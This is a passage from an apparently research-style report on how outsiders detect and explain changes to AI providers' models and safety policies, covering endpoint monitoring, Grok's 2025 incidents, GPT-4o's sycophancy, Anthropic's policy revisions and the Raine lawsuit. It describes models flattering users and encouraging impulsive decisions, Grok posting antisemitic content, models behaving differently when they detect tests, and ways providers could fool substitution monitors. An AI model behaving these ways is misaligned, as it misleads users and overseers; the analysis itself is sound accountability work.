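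In experiments, the method could detect one step of additional training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. The researchers watched 189 endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius AI, said it made changes regularly.

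The main limitation is access to log probabilities. Only 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned them. A table in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists Anthropic among the companies that did not offer log probabilities in March 2025.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues later found a method that needs only the model's ordinary output. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose its most likely token, so most prompts produce the same first token every time. But for some prompts, which the researchers call "border inputs", two tokens are almost equally likely and the first token varies. A tiny change to the model can break this near-tie, so that the model produces only one of the two.

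To find border inputs, the researchers send random one-token prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. They sample five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference, then three times each at every later check. Three samples of one prompt prove little, because a prompt with two equally likely answers will give the same answer all three times in a quarter of checks. The chance that all five prompts do so in the same check is about one in 1,000.

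Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints in this way for 23 days and found eight changes, counting only those that lasted at least four days. One matched an entry in Together AI's changelog, which recorded that requests for a Mistral model now went to an entirely different model. Two others may have been similar replacements.

Eight changes in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the 0.86 in the earlier study. The two studies used different endpoints and thresholds, so the higher rate is not evidence that changes became more common. The border-input study also mostly covered inexpensive models, so its rate may not apply to the leading companies' best models. The method fails if the provider hides the beginning of the model's reasoning, as Amazon did for two of OpenAI's open-weight models.

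### Changes that are hard to detect

Cai and colleagues tested how well such methods work when a provider wants to hide a substitution. Programs trained to recognize a model's writing style did no better than chance at distinguishing quantized models from the originals. Gao and colleagues' test had less than 20 per cent power against one form of quantization in the smaller models, compared with a median of 77.4 per cent in the original study, which covered several kinds of alteration and model.

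Detection is even harder when only some of the answers come from the substitute. When a fifth of them did, the test did no better than chance, even on the larger models. A company that tries a new safeguard on a fifth of its requests would create the same problem without intending to deceive anyone. If it assigns the experiment by account, a researcher with one account will see either the full change or none of it. Using several accounts would help, but the researcher still wouldn't know how the company had divided its users.

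A provider could also recognize the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues consider trusted execution environments the strongest defence. These are protected parts of a processor that can prove which software and weights they are running. In a test with 64 simultaneous requests, using one reduced the tokens produced per second by less than 3 per cent. But providers would have to adopt them, and the proof would cover only the parts of the system that ran inside them.

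Contracts can also hinder these tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies they studied either restrict benchmarking in their terms of service or prohibit competitive uses in ways that might discourage outside tests.

### Working out what kind of change occurred

None of these tests directly identifies which layer changed. The monitors react to new weights, an edited system prompt or a different graphics chip. Abraham and Bucknall also found no company that discloses routing in its API responses. The form of a refusal can be a clue. GPT-5 sometimes returned an error message saying that OpenAI had "limited access to this content for safety reasons", while GPT-4.1 always refused in ordinary sentences. An error message suggests a separate filter. A refusal in ordinary sentences is more likely to come from the model itself, though a filter could also insert one.

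Using two kinds of test together can narrow the possible explanations for a result. The log-probability monitor flagged no changes on the 19 OpenAI endpoints it tracked in 2025, and the researchers running it were recording GPT-4.1 in August, when AI Watchman found more refusals about Israel. If GPT-4.1 was among the 19, OpenAI probably didn't replace its weights that month. The remaining explanations would be chance or a safeguard that reacts only to certain subjects, which the monitor's prompt, "x", would not trigger.

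A change in how often a model refuses requests doesn't show that the company changed its safety policy. A company that quantizes its model to save money may alter the refusal rate without intending to. Researchers can check whether unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic, changed on the same date. If only the answers about weapons changed, a change to the safeguards is the more likely cause, though not certain.

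Fixed test sets are also becoming less reliable because newer models more often detect that they are being tested. If a model refuses more often when it detects a test, and a new version detects 90 per cent of tests instead of 50, the measured refusal rate would rise even if ordinary users got the same answers as before. Another risk is that published prompts can end up in a later model's training data.

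Adding new prompts in each round helps reveal whether a model has learned the old ones. If refusals rise on the old prompts but not on comparable new ones, it probably has. New prompts that still read like an exam do little to stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. Real users' requests, with their typing errors and irrelevant details, are harder for a model to identify as a test.

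## Working out why a safeguard changed

A researcher may know when a safeguard changed and in which layer, but still have only a guess about why. "Why" can mean which edit made the product behave differently, which outsiders can sometimes work out by experiment. It can also mean why the company made the edit. That depends on what people inside the company knew and wanted, so public artifacts are only indirect evidence of it.

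### Comparing rival explanations

It helps to list the plausible explanations, and what each one predicts, before looking for evidence. Six explanations cover most cases. In the table, over-refusal means that a model refuses too many harmless requests.

| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Other edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | Hours or days after something goes wrong | Addresses the particular fault | Few, mostly in the same product |
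| Competition | Near a launch, the company's own or a rival's | Mentions competitors or drops costly duties | Rivals loosen similar rules |
| Legal duty | Near the date a law takes effect | Borrows the law's terms | Other companies under the same law make similar edits |
| Government pressure | After a demand, often before a deadline | Permits the use in dispute | Exceptions for government customers |
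| Over-refusal | After complaints or with a new model | Names harmless requests to allow | Rules on dangerous requests stay or tighten |
| Technical correction | Whenever someone finds the fault | Restores earlier text or behaviour | Changes to code, with no change in policy |

Evidence helps decide between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. For example, Anthropic replaced Claude Code's "defensive security tasks only" rule with one that allows authorized testing and contests but still forbids attacks on many targets at once. This is the change we would expect if Anthropic were correcting over-refusal. But we would expect much the same wording if it were responding to competition, because a security engineer who keeps getting refusals may switch to a rival's tool. To separate the two, a researcher could check whether users had complained about refusals, or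 whether a rival had just relaxed its own rule.

Several explanations can also be true together. A complaint about refusals may persuade a company to act only because it is losing customers.

### Why closeness in time is weak evidence

People often infer a cause from an edit that closely follows a news story, a lawsuit or a rival's launch. How much this is worth depends on how often the company makes edits anyway. If edits come at random times but at a steady average rate, then

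chance of at least one edit in a period = 1 − e^(−edits per day × days)

A company that edits its prompts once a week on average has a 63 per cent chance of making an edit in any given seven days. Suppose a certain kind of incident, when it prompts an edit, always does so within a week. An edit within a week of the incident is then only about 1.6 times (1 ÷ 0.63) as likely if the incident prompted one as if it didn't. For a company that averages one edit a year, the chance of a coincidental edit in that week is 1.9 per cent, so an edit that soon is about 53 times as likely if the incident prompted one.

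The test is more useful if it counts only edits on the same subject, because a company may change its prompts every week but its rule on exploits only twice a year. Edits cluster around product launches, so the formula underestimates how common coincidences are near a launch.

A second problem arises when someone starts with the edit and searches the news for a cause. If five events could each explain an edit, and each has a one-in-five chance of falling in the week before it, the chance that at least one does is 67 per cent. A researcher can guard against this by also looking for similar events that were not followed by an edit.

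The order of events is often better evidence than the time between them, since a cause has to come first. China's proposed export controls are an unlikely reason for Moonshot's cut to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills because they were proposed after the cut.

### Grok in May and July 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok's account on the social network X began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. One user had asked about the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The behaviour stopped within a few hours.

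Outsiders had no official prompts to compare, because xAI began publishing them only after this incident. The replies suggested a new instruction, since they concerned a single topic, appeared suddenly in unrelated conversations and soon stopped. A company can also swap a model's weights within hours, but it would be odd for retraining to make a model keep bringing up one subject by accident.

xAI confirmed that the prompt was the cause. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, it blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It did not say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out. Nor does the statement explain why anyone made the edit. The xAI engineer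 Igor Babuschkin had given a similar explanation for an earlier prompt change, blaming an employee who hadn't asked anyone for confirmation, in a since-deleted post that Willison quotes. xAI may have had poor control over who could edit the prompt, or it may have found a lone employee a convenient explanation.

In July, outsiders could study a public prompt, but they focused on the wrong lines if xAI's account is right. xAI had added two instructions to the version in its repository. Grok was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and it was not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) dates the update to the weekend of 5 and 6 July. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, cites a programmer who dated it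 to Monday 7 July.

On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line the same day, which looked like an admission that the line was to blame. Michigan Public reported that the behaviour appeared to stem from the weekend's update, and on 10 July Willison's "best guess" was that the two new lines had caused it.

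xAI gave a different explanation late on 11 July. According to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a change to other code at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally added a set of old instructions to the prompt. *Groks instructies*, a repost of the full statement, lists eleven of them. xAI said it had removed instructions in experiments to find the ones responsible, and it blamed three.

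| Lines in the public prompt that outsiders suspected | Unpublished lines that xAI blamed |
|---|---|
| "Assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" | "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" |
| "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" | "Understand the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect it |
| | "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging" |

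The timing slightly supports xAI's account. The public lines had probably been in use for a day or more before the worst posts, while the old instructions had been active for only hours. xAI shut the bot down at 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, which matches its claim that the faulty update was live for 16 hours.

The wording also favours xAI's account, because an instruction to reflect the tone of a post would explain why Grok echoed extremists, while an instruction to distrust the media would not. However, Engadget reports that some replies contained unprompted Nazi references, which the instruction about tone explains less well.

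Some evidence also supports the claim that the added instructions were old. One of them told Grok not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", and Quiroz-Gutierrez describes a similar warning in the prompt from May. But the line about offending people was never in the public repository, so outsiders can't check its age.

On 15 July, xAI restored a prompt allowing "politically incorrect" answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. If that line had been enough to cause the antisemitic posts, they should have returned, but The Decoder mentions no repeat. This natural experiment is useful but imperfect, because xAI had changed other parts of the system in between.

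The same article describes a New York Times experiment on the public prompts. Reporters gave Grok the prompts from different dates through the API and asked it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. By 11 July, the updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions. A business version of Grok that didn't use those prompts gave much more neutral answers. The public edits therefore seem to have caused the political shift that users had complained about.

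The experiment can't show what caused the antisemitic posts, because it used political questions instead of threads from X and did not include the unpublished instructions. The Decoder nevertheless lists the "politically incorrect" instruction as their cause. A better test would give the same model real threads with all eleven instructions, then remove one at a time and count the extremist replies. xAI described such experiments but published no results.

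xAI had described the cause as independent of the underlying language model, but Musk wrote on 12 July that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" to fix the problem with the system prompt (Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*). The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, made the related point that a small edit to the prompt does not push other companies' models into Nazism. xAI and Musk could both be partly right, since the old instructions may have set off the posts in a model whose training had left it unusually easy to push that way.

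It remains unknown who changed the code, why the old instructions were still available to it, and how often Grok would have produced such posts without them.

xAI's next explanation was much easier to check. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, it said that Grok 4, asked for its surname, had searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. The public instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity addresses that fault, so it is good evidence of why xAI made the edit, although it doesn't prove that the edit worked.

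### ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that it flattered them absurdly, which researchers call sycophancy. The model's sycophancy also included encouraging anger and impulsive decisions.

The artifact in this case was a pair of leaked prompts. OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin wrote that the company had "launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had found a fix. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, compared copies Pliny had captured before and after the fix. OpenAI had deleted the instruction "Try to match the user’s vibe" and added one to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

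Some commentators understandably concluded that the deleted line had caused the flattery. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, wrote that "we know exactly what OpenAI modified to trigger this return to normal". Willison (2025) was more open about the gap in the evidence, writing on 30 April that "in the absence of a denial I've decided to believe that's what happened".

Soon afterwards, OpenAI denied that the line was the cause, and Willison added that other observers had seen it in the prompt for much longer. Because the line was there before the flattery began, it is a poor explanation for why the flattery started suddenly. The diff correctly showed a temporary fix, which readers had mistaken for the cause.

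OpenAI itself attributed the problem to training. On 29 April, it first said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail. OpenAI scores answers during reinforcement learning using several reward signals, and the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

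OpenAI also explained how the update had passed its review. The automated tests looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update anyway. By Sunday 27 April it had seen the problem, and it edited the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about a day.

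Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) largely confirm this account and add a commercial motive in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. For this New York Times investigation, they interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke without the company's approval. Four said that users in the trial were more likely to return daily to the version OpenAI chose, known internally as HH. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking.

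Lambert (2025) reports in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that many respected people in AI thought OpenAI had intended the flattery. Lambert disagreed and called it a training and evaluation error, partly because the people who train models' behaviour said they weren't thinking about user retention.

The later interviews suggest that this choice was too simple. The people who trained HH may never have aimed for flattery, but OpenAI selected HH from several candidates partly because users came back more often. If flattery brings users back, selecting models this way favours flattering ones even when nobody asks for them.

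OpenAI's explanation also doesn't account for all of the behaviour. The company went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said that "the last couple of" updates were sycophantic. If the thumbs-up signal was new in April, something else must have contributed to the flattery in March. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and has not published how much each training change contributed.

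### Anthropic's insider standard in May 2025

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy on 14 May 2025. Eight days later it announced that it was releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the level that requires stronger protection against theft of a model's weights. The revision had narrowed that requirement so that Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop theft by employees with any access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic published a redline, which confirms the edit itself.

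Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that the timing suggested Anthropic might have found that its security did not meet the old standard and lowered the standard to fit. If so, it could have been out of compliance between deciding that the model needed ASL-3 and revising the policy. Greenblatt presented this as a concern and listed innocent alternatives. For example, Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep, or made its decision about the model only after the revision.

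Anthropic described the change as minor and justified it by citing the threats ASL-3 was meant to address. It argued that amateurs seeking help with biological or chemical weapons were unlikely to get it by stealing the weights, and that the risks from a model that could do the work of a junior AI researcher did not depend on theft.

Greenblatt thought this reasoning was weak. Other groups might steal a valuable model for their own reasons and spread it until it reached people who wanted weapons. Criminal hackers also often break into an employee's account and use that person's access, so a standard that excludes many employees may offer less protection against outsiders too. How much less depends on how many employees have the relevant access, which Anthropic did not disclose.

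The timing is probably not a coincidence. Anthropic had last revised the policy on 31 March, so it was not making such changes every week. But a connection between the revision and the launch doesn't establish the motive. A company about to apply a standard for the first time has to compare it with its actual security, and may find that a requirement is badly drafted or pointless, or that the company can't meet it. Either finding would explain an edit just before the launch.

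Greenblatt's criticism of the process applies even if the company's reasons are good, because a revision so close to a launch gives outsiders little time to object.

Three facts that the redline doesn't reveal would help to distinguish the explanations: the date on which Anthropic decided that the model needed ASL-3, the results of any security assessment before 14 May, and whether the company had changed its security to meet the old standard. If Anthropic had met the old standard before the revision, that would rule out the worrying explanation.

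### Anthropic's rewrite of its framework in February 2026

In version 3.0 of the same policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its security was inadequate. It kept a promise to delay, but only under conditions that depend on its competitors. Many readers would infer that competition had made the old promise too hard to keep.

Anthropic gave nearly the same reason, calling the new commitments "more realistic" for a company acting alone. A company has an incentive to present a retreat as realism, so its statement alone doesn't establish why the policy changed. The footnote about competitors in version 2.2 offers some support, because it shows that the argument predates the rewrite.

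OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made similar edits that let them take competitors into account. Competition would affect all three companies, while a problem specific to Anthropic would not explain the other two companies' edits. The companies may also have copied one another's wording.

Government pressure is a plausible rival explanation because, in the same month, the US Department of Defense was publicly pressing Anthropic to lift its restrictions on military uses of Claude. But that dispute concerned mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so a concession would most likely have appeared in Anthropic's usage rules or its contract. Anthropic publicly refused the demand within days of publishing version 3.0. The pressure could still have affected the company's general willingness to make promises, but the rewritten text contains no evidence of this.

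California's law on frontier AI probably explains a different part of the rewrite, in which Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits out of its main policy. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and justify material changes to it. Anthropic had started a separate compliance framework in December 2025. Zhu found that the audit commitments had moved to this framework, and that one of its provisions follows the law's language almost word for word. However, the law does not require a company to give up a promise to pause.

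The law could still have had an indirect effect. Once a framework has legal force, every firm promise in it becomes a possible liability, and a cautious lawyer might want fewer of them. If that were the reason, we would expect Anthropic to drop even promises that were easy to keep, whereas under competitive pressure it would mainly drop the hard ones. Anthropic did drop its promise to maintain a list of risky capabilities, which cannot have been hard to keep, but it may have done so simply because the list no longer fitted the new structure.

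Even if competition was the real reason, critics can reasonably object that it was a bad one. A promise to pause matters most when rivals are moving ahead, because that is when a company would otherwise be tempted to continue. Anthropic's answer, in effect, is that stopping alone would leave frontier AI to less careful developers. Evidence about motives can't settle whether the decision was right.

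How Anthropic reached the decision remains unknown. It might have concluded on principle that unilateral promises were a mistake, or it might have expected to break one soon and removed it first. Internal forecasts of when a model would trigger the pause would help distinguish these possibilities.

### How strong the four claims are

The grades below apply to the most plausible causal claim in each case. "Strong" means at least two partly independent kinds of evidence support the claim, and no rival claim explains that evidence as well as it does. "Weak" means the public evidence fits at least one rival claim about equally well.

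| Claim | Grade | Evidence that could change the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Old instructions set off Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 | Moderate | An outside test that removes the instructions one at a time |
| Training that gave too much weight to users' approval made GPT-4o more flattering | Strong | Results from training the model without the new reward signal |
| Anthropic narrowed its insider standard because it could not meet the old one | Weak | A security assessment from before 14 May 2025 |
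| Competition led Anthropic to drop its unilateral promise to pause | Moderate | Internal drafts or forecasts from before the rewrite |

The claim about GPT-4o gets the highest grade because OpenAI employees, including some who spoke without permission, described the same cause as the company. They may have relied on the same internal investigation, so their accounts are not fully independent of the company's. The explanation for Grok's May incident is stronger than the one for July because the behaviour itself pointed to a new instruction and no rival explanation fits well. The motive for the May edit is still unknown.

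Claims about intent would get lower grades. For instance, there is much weaker evidence that OpenAI deliberately made ChatGPT flattering than that its training had this effect.

### Why companies announce fewer of their weakenings

The same difficulty arises for patterns across many revisions. Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organizations for why companies fully announce changes less often when they weaken safeguards than when they strengthen them.

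One possible reason is structural secrecy, a concept the sociologist Diane Vaughan used to explain NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In a large organization, each specialist sees only part of the work, and nobody sees how all the small departures from the rules add up. With a safety framework, the security team might edit one section and the policy team another, while the person who writes the changelog remembers only the main themes.

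The other is decoupling, an idea Zhu takes from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan and the organization theorist Nils Brunsson. In decoupling, an organization keeps up a formal display that satisfies outsiders while its actual work follows other needs. Such an organization would probably advertise its new commitments and say less about the ones it loosens.

Zhu argues that the gap between weakenings and strengthenings fits decoupling better, because specialization alone would not explain why omissions favour one direction. Vague descriptions of groups of changes fit structural secrecy. Zhu does not infer intent from either pattern and notes that changelog writers may simply be advocates of the new measures.

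That last possibility makes the two explanations hard to separate. A new commitment usually has a team that worked on it and wants people to know, while a deleted clause may have no such team and so is easier to forget. Specialization could produce the same gap between weakenings and strengthenings even if no one was trying to protect the company's image.

Some of Zhu's other results also fit inattention. Companies failed to fully announce 94 of 151 new commitments (62 per cent), which would be strange if they mainly wanted to advertise improvements. They also failed to fully announce six of the eight commitments that they had moved to a companion document or a section of recommendations. A company has little reason to hide that it moved a commitment to another document at full strength. However, a move to non-binding recommendations does weaken the commitment, and eight cases are too few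 to support much of a conclusion.

Decoupling in its full sense also includes the gap between what an organization says publicly and what it does, and two versions of a framework show only what the organization says publicly.

Researchers could learn more from the drafts of a changelog than from its published text. If a draft said a safeguard had been weakened and the final version did not, someone who knew about the change removed it from the text. If no draft mentioned the change, an oversight is more likely, though the writer may have decided to leave it out before starting.

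## What reconstructions can do for outside accountability

A documented change to a safeguard has consequences only if someone can act on it. Reporters can ask the company to explain the change, and courts and regulators can demand records that outsiders could not reconstruct. So far, dated versions of companies' documents have helped start such inquiries more than they have helped resolve them.

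### Monitors and journalists

The Midas Project's AI Policy Watchtower logs changes to AI companies' policies, whether or not the companies announced them. Zhu points out that it does not measure how often companies leave changes out of their own accounts. But a reporter can learn of an edit from the log while the company still has to defend it, whereas a systematic study may take months.

Other groups use the documents to grade companies. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly from public material, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened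 or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. The version history clearly supports this for Anthropic. For Meta, the change Zhu highlights is about releasing a high-risk model, which isn't quite the same as pausing development.

Mistral, which got a failing grade, replied that the index penalizes companies that release their weights, because their customers build in their own safety controls. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the index's survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. He has a stake in saying so, but five of the nine companies completed the survey, and he recalled almost no interest in the first one.

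Journalists often need only one version of a text. Lin and colleagues cite two news reports from August 2025 that relied on internal instructions, and neither needed to show that the company had changed anything. One revealed that Meta's guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The other revealed Grok personas, including one that xAI had told to behave as a "crazy conspiracist".

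Groups that scrutinize AI companies can face subpoenas, and whatever a subpoena's purpose, answering it leaves a small group with less time and money for monitoring. OpenAI sent subpoenas to The Midas Project and to Encode, an advocacy group that supported California's AI safety law, SB 53. The recipients said OpenAI wanted their private communications about the bill and details of their funders, which they called intimidation. OpenAI said the subpoenas were part of its legal dispute with Elon Musk and were meant to preserve evidence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

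### OpenAI's behaviour rules in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT about his distress. His parents sued OpenAI in August. On 22 October they amended their complaint to argue that OpenAI had deliberately removed protections, citing dated copies of the company's rules as evidence.

The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, quotes three sets of rules. The later two are versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave.

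| Date | What the rules told ChatGPT to do |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for inappropriate content, including content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm |
| 8 May 2024 | Let users "feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support, provide crisis resources, and "not change or quit the conversation" |
| 12 February 2025 | "Never change or quit the conversation", and "try to prevent imminent real-world harm"; self-harm is not on the list of disallowed content |

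Ostrovsky (2025) notes in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* that the 2024 and 2025 rules also prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, called this a contradiction, because the model had to continue the conversation without making things worse.

The lawyers told Ostrovsky that the amendment changed their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages. Dated rules help with that argument because they show that someone at OpenAI considered the subject and changed the wording, but they don't show why. The lawyers say OpenAI wanted to keep users engaged. Another possible reason is that OpenAI decided a flat refusal is a bad way to treat someone in crisis, which fits the instruction to provide crisis resources.

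Some of the lawyers' claims go further than the texts they quote. They write that the 2022 rules required ChatGPT to refuse "any discussion" of suicide, but the quoted rule covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. A message from someone who feels hopeless might not be covered. Elsewhere in the complaint, they write that the May 2024 Model Spec still required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests, so OpenAI had not dropped all refusals.

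The lawyers and Ostrovsky also describe the February 2025 change differently. The lawyers say OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content, while Ostrovsky says OpenAI introduced a list that omitted it. If the list was new, OpenAI could not have removed anything from it, although the omission might still matter. A diff of the two Model Specs would show which description is more accurate.

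The link between the rules and Adam's conversations is harder to establish. He started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, so none of his regular use came under the 2022 rules. The lawyers stress that his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 in April, after the February revision. But they also say ChatGPT was discussing suicide methods with him by January, so the February revision can't have started those discussions.

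A Model Spec's date also doesn't show when a model began to follow it. To connect the February text to a conversation in March, the lawyers would need to know which version of GPT-4o answered and whether OpenAI had trained it on the new rules.

The lawyers also rely on test results in the GPT-5 system card. GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on a single-prompt test about self-harm instructions, but 73.5 per cent on a test with longer conversations. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with single prompts. The gap is good evidence that the single-prompt test missed failures. But the card's scores for older models come from their latest versions, so 73.5 per cent may not describe the version Adam used. There is stronger evidence for the general problem in OpenAI's statement of 26 August 2025, where the company said its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in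 long interactions".

OpenAI replied in court on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it. OpenAI also blamed misuse and pointed out that its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the same day, OpenAI promised to make its case respectfully.

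Edelson objected that OpenAI had ignored the family's main facts, including that it "twice changed its Model Spec", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. The family's version history concerns what OpenAI decided, but OpenAI's defence was largely about a different question, what caused the death. Even if every date in the complaint is right and OpenAI did weaken its rules, the family would still have to prove causation for OpenAI to be legally responsible.

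The courts are far from an answer. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) concerns a petition to coordinate Raine with other ChatGPT lawsuits. In July 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers told a judge that the number of suits could grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, and the litigation could last years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). In August, the judge approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

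Litigation could eventually produce better evidence than the public record does, such as drafts of the Model Spec or messages about why OpenAI changed it. Lin and colleagues report that a criminal court in Shanghai has already examined system prompts, and sentenced two developers to prison after finding that they had written and modified the prompts to get around the ethical limits of an AI companion app.

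### The Midas Project's allegation under SB 53

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish and forbids misleading statements about compliance. A company that breaks a commitment in its framework may therefore be violating the law.

The Midas Project made such an allegation within weeks. In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework calls for special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project compared this requirement with what OpenAI had published about the release and said OpenAI did not appear to have put those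 safeguards in place.

OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" and that The Midas Project had misread the framework. It wrote in the model's system card that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said the model had not shown that ability in its tests and that the company's internal experts agreed. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had used the system card to clarify it.

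Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. It also questioned whether OpenAI could rule out long-range autonomy, since an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on proxies.

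The objection about autonomy is weaker than the one about wording because a model can rank above its competitors on a benchmark without having passed OpenAI's threshold. Anyone can check the objection about wording by reading the framework and judging whether it makes the safeguards depend on autonomy. If it doesn't, OpenAI's tests of autonomy are irrelevant to whether the safeguards are required.

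A tracker that covered only the framework would have missed this dispute, because OpenAI put its narrower reading in the system card. OpenAI was either explaining what the framework had always meant, which changed nothing, or adding a condition, which loosened the rule without any edit to the framework.

California's Attorney General can investigate and seek penalties, which Nolan reports could reach millions of dollars. In February 2026 the office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

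### What the law requires when a framework changes

Zhu describes the rules for revising frameworks in California and the European Union as of September 2026. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. Companies that have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months and attach a changelog to each update explaining how and why the framework changed. They must also send each update within five business days to the AI Office, which supervises these rules for the EU.

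A company can meet both sets of duties without listing the commitments it changed. For example, Anthropic says in its Frontier Compliance Framework's changelog entry for 2 March 2026 that it revised the risk tiers in "all four systemic risk categories" to fit its "evolving threat models and capability assessments". Anthropic explains how and why the framework changed, but doesn't say whether any tier became stricter.

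Readers can see what changed in the new text only if they still have the old one. Neither duty, as Zhu describes it, requires a company to keep earlier versions online.

SB 53 also leaves "material modification" undefined, so the company is the first to decide whether an edit counts as one. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI owed the public a revised framework and a justification if its new condition was a material modification, but not if it was only a clarification.

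### A duty to list every material change

Zhu proposes an "enumeration duty" that would require companies to list every material change to a commitment and say whether each one strengthened or weakened it. Readers must be able to check the list against the text. A redline would satisfy the duty.

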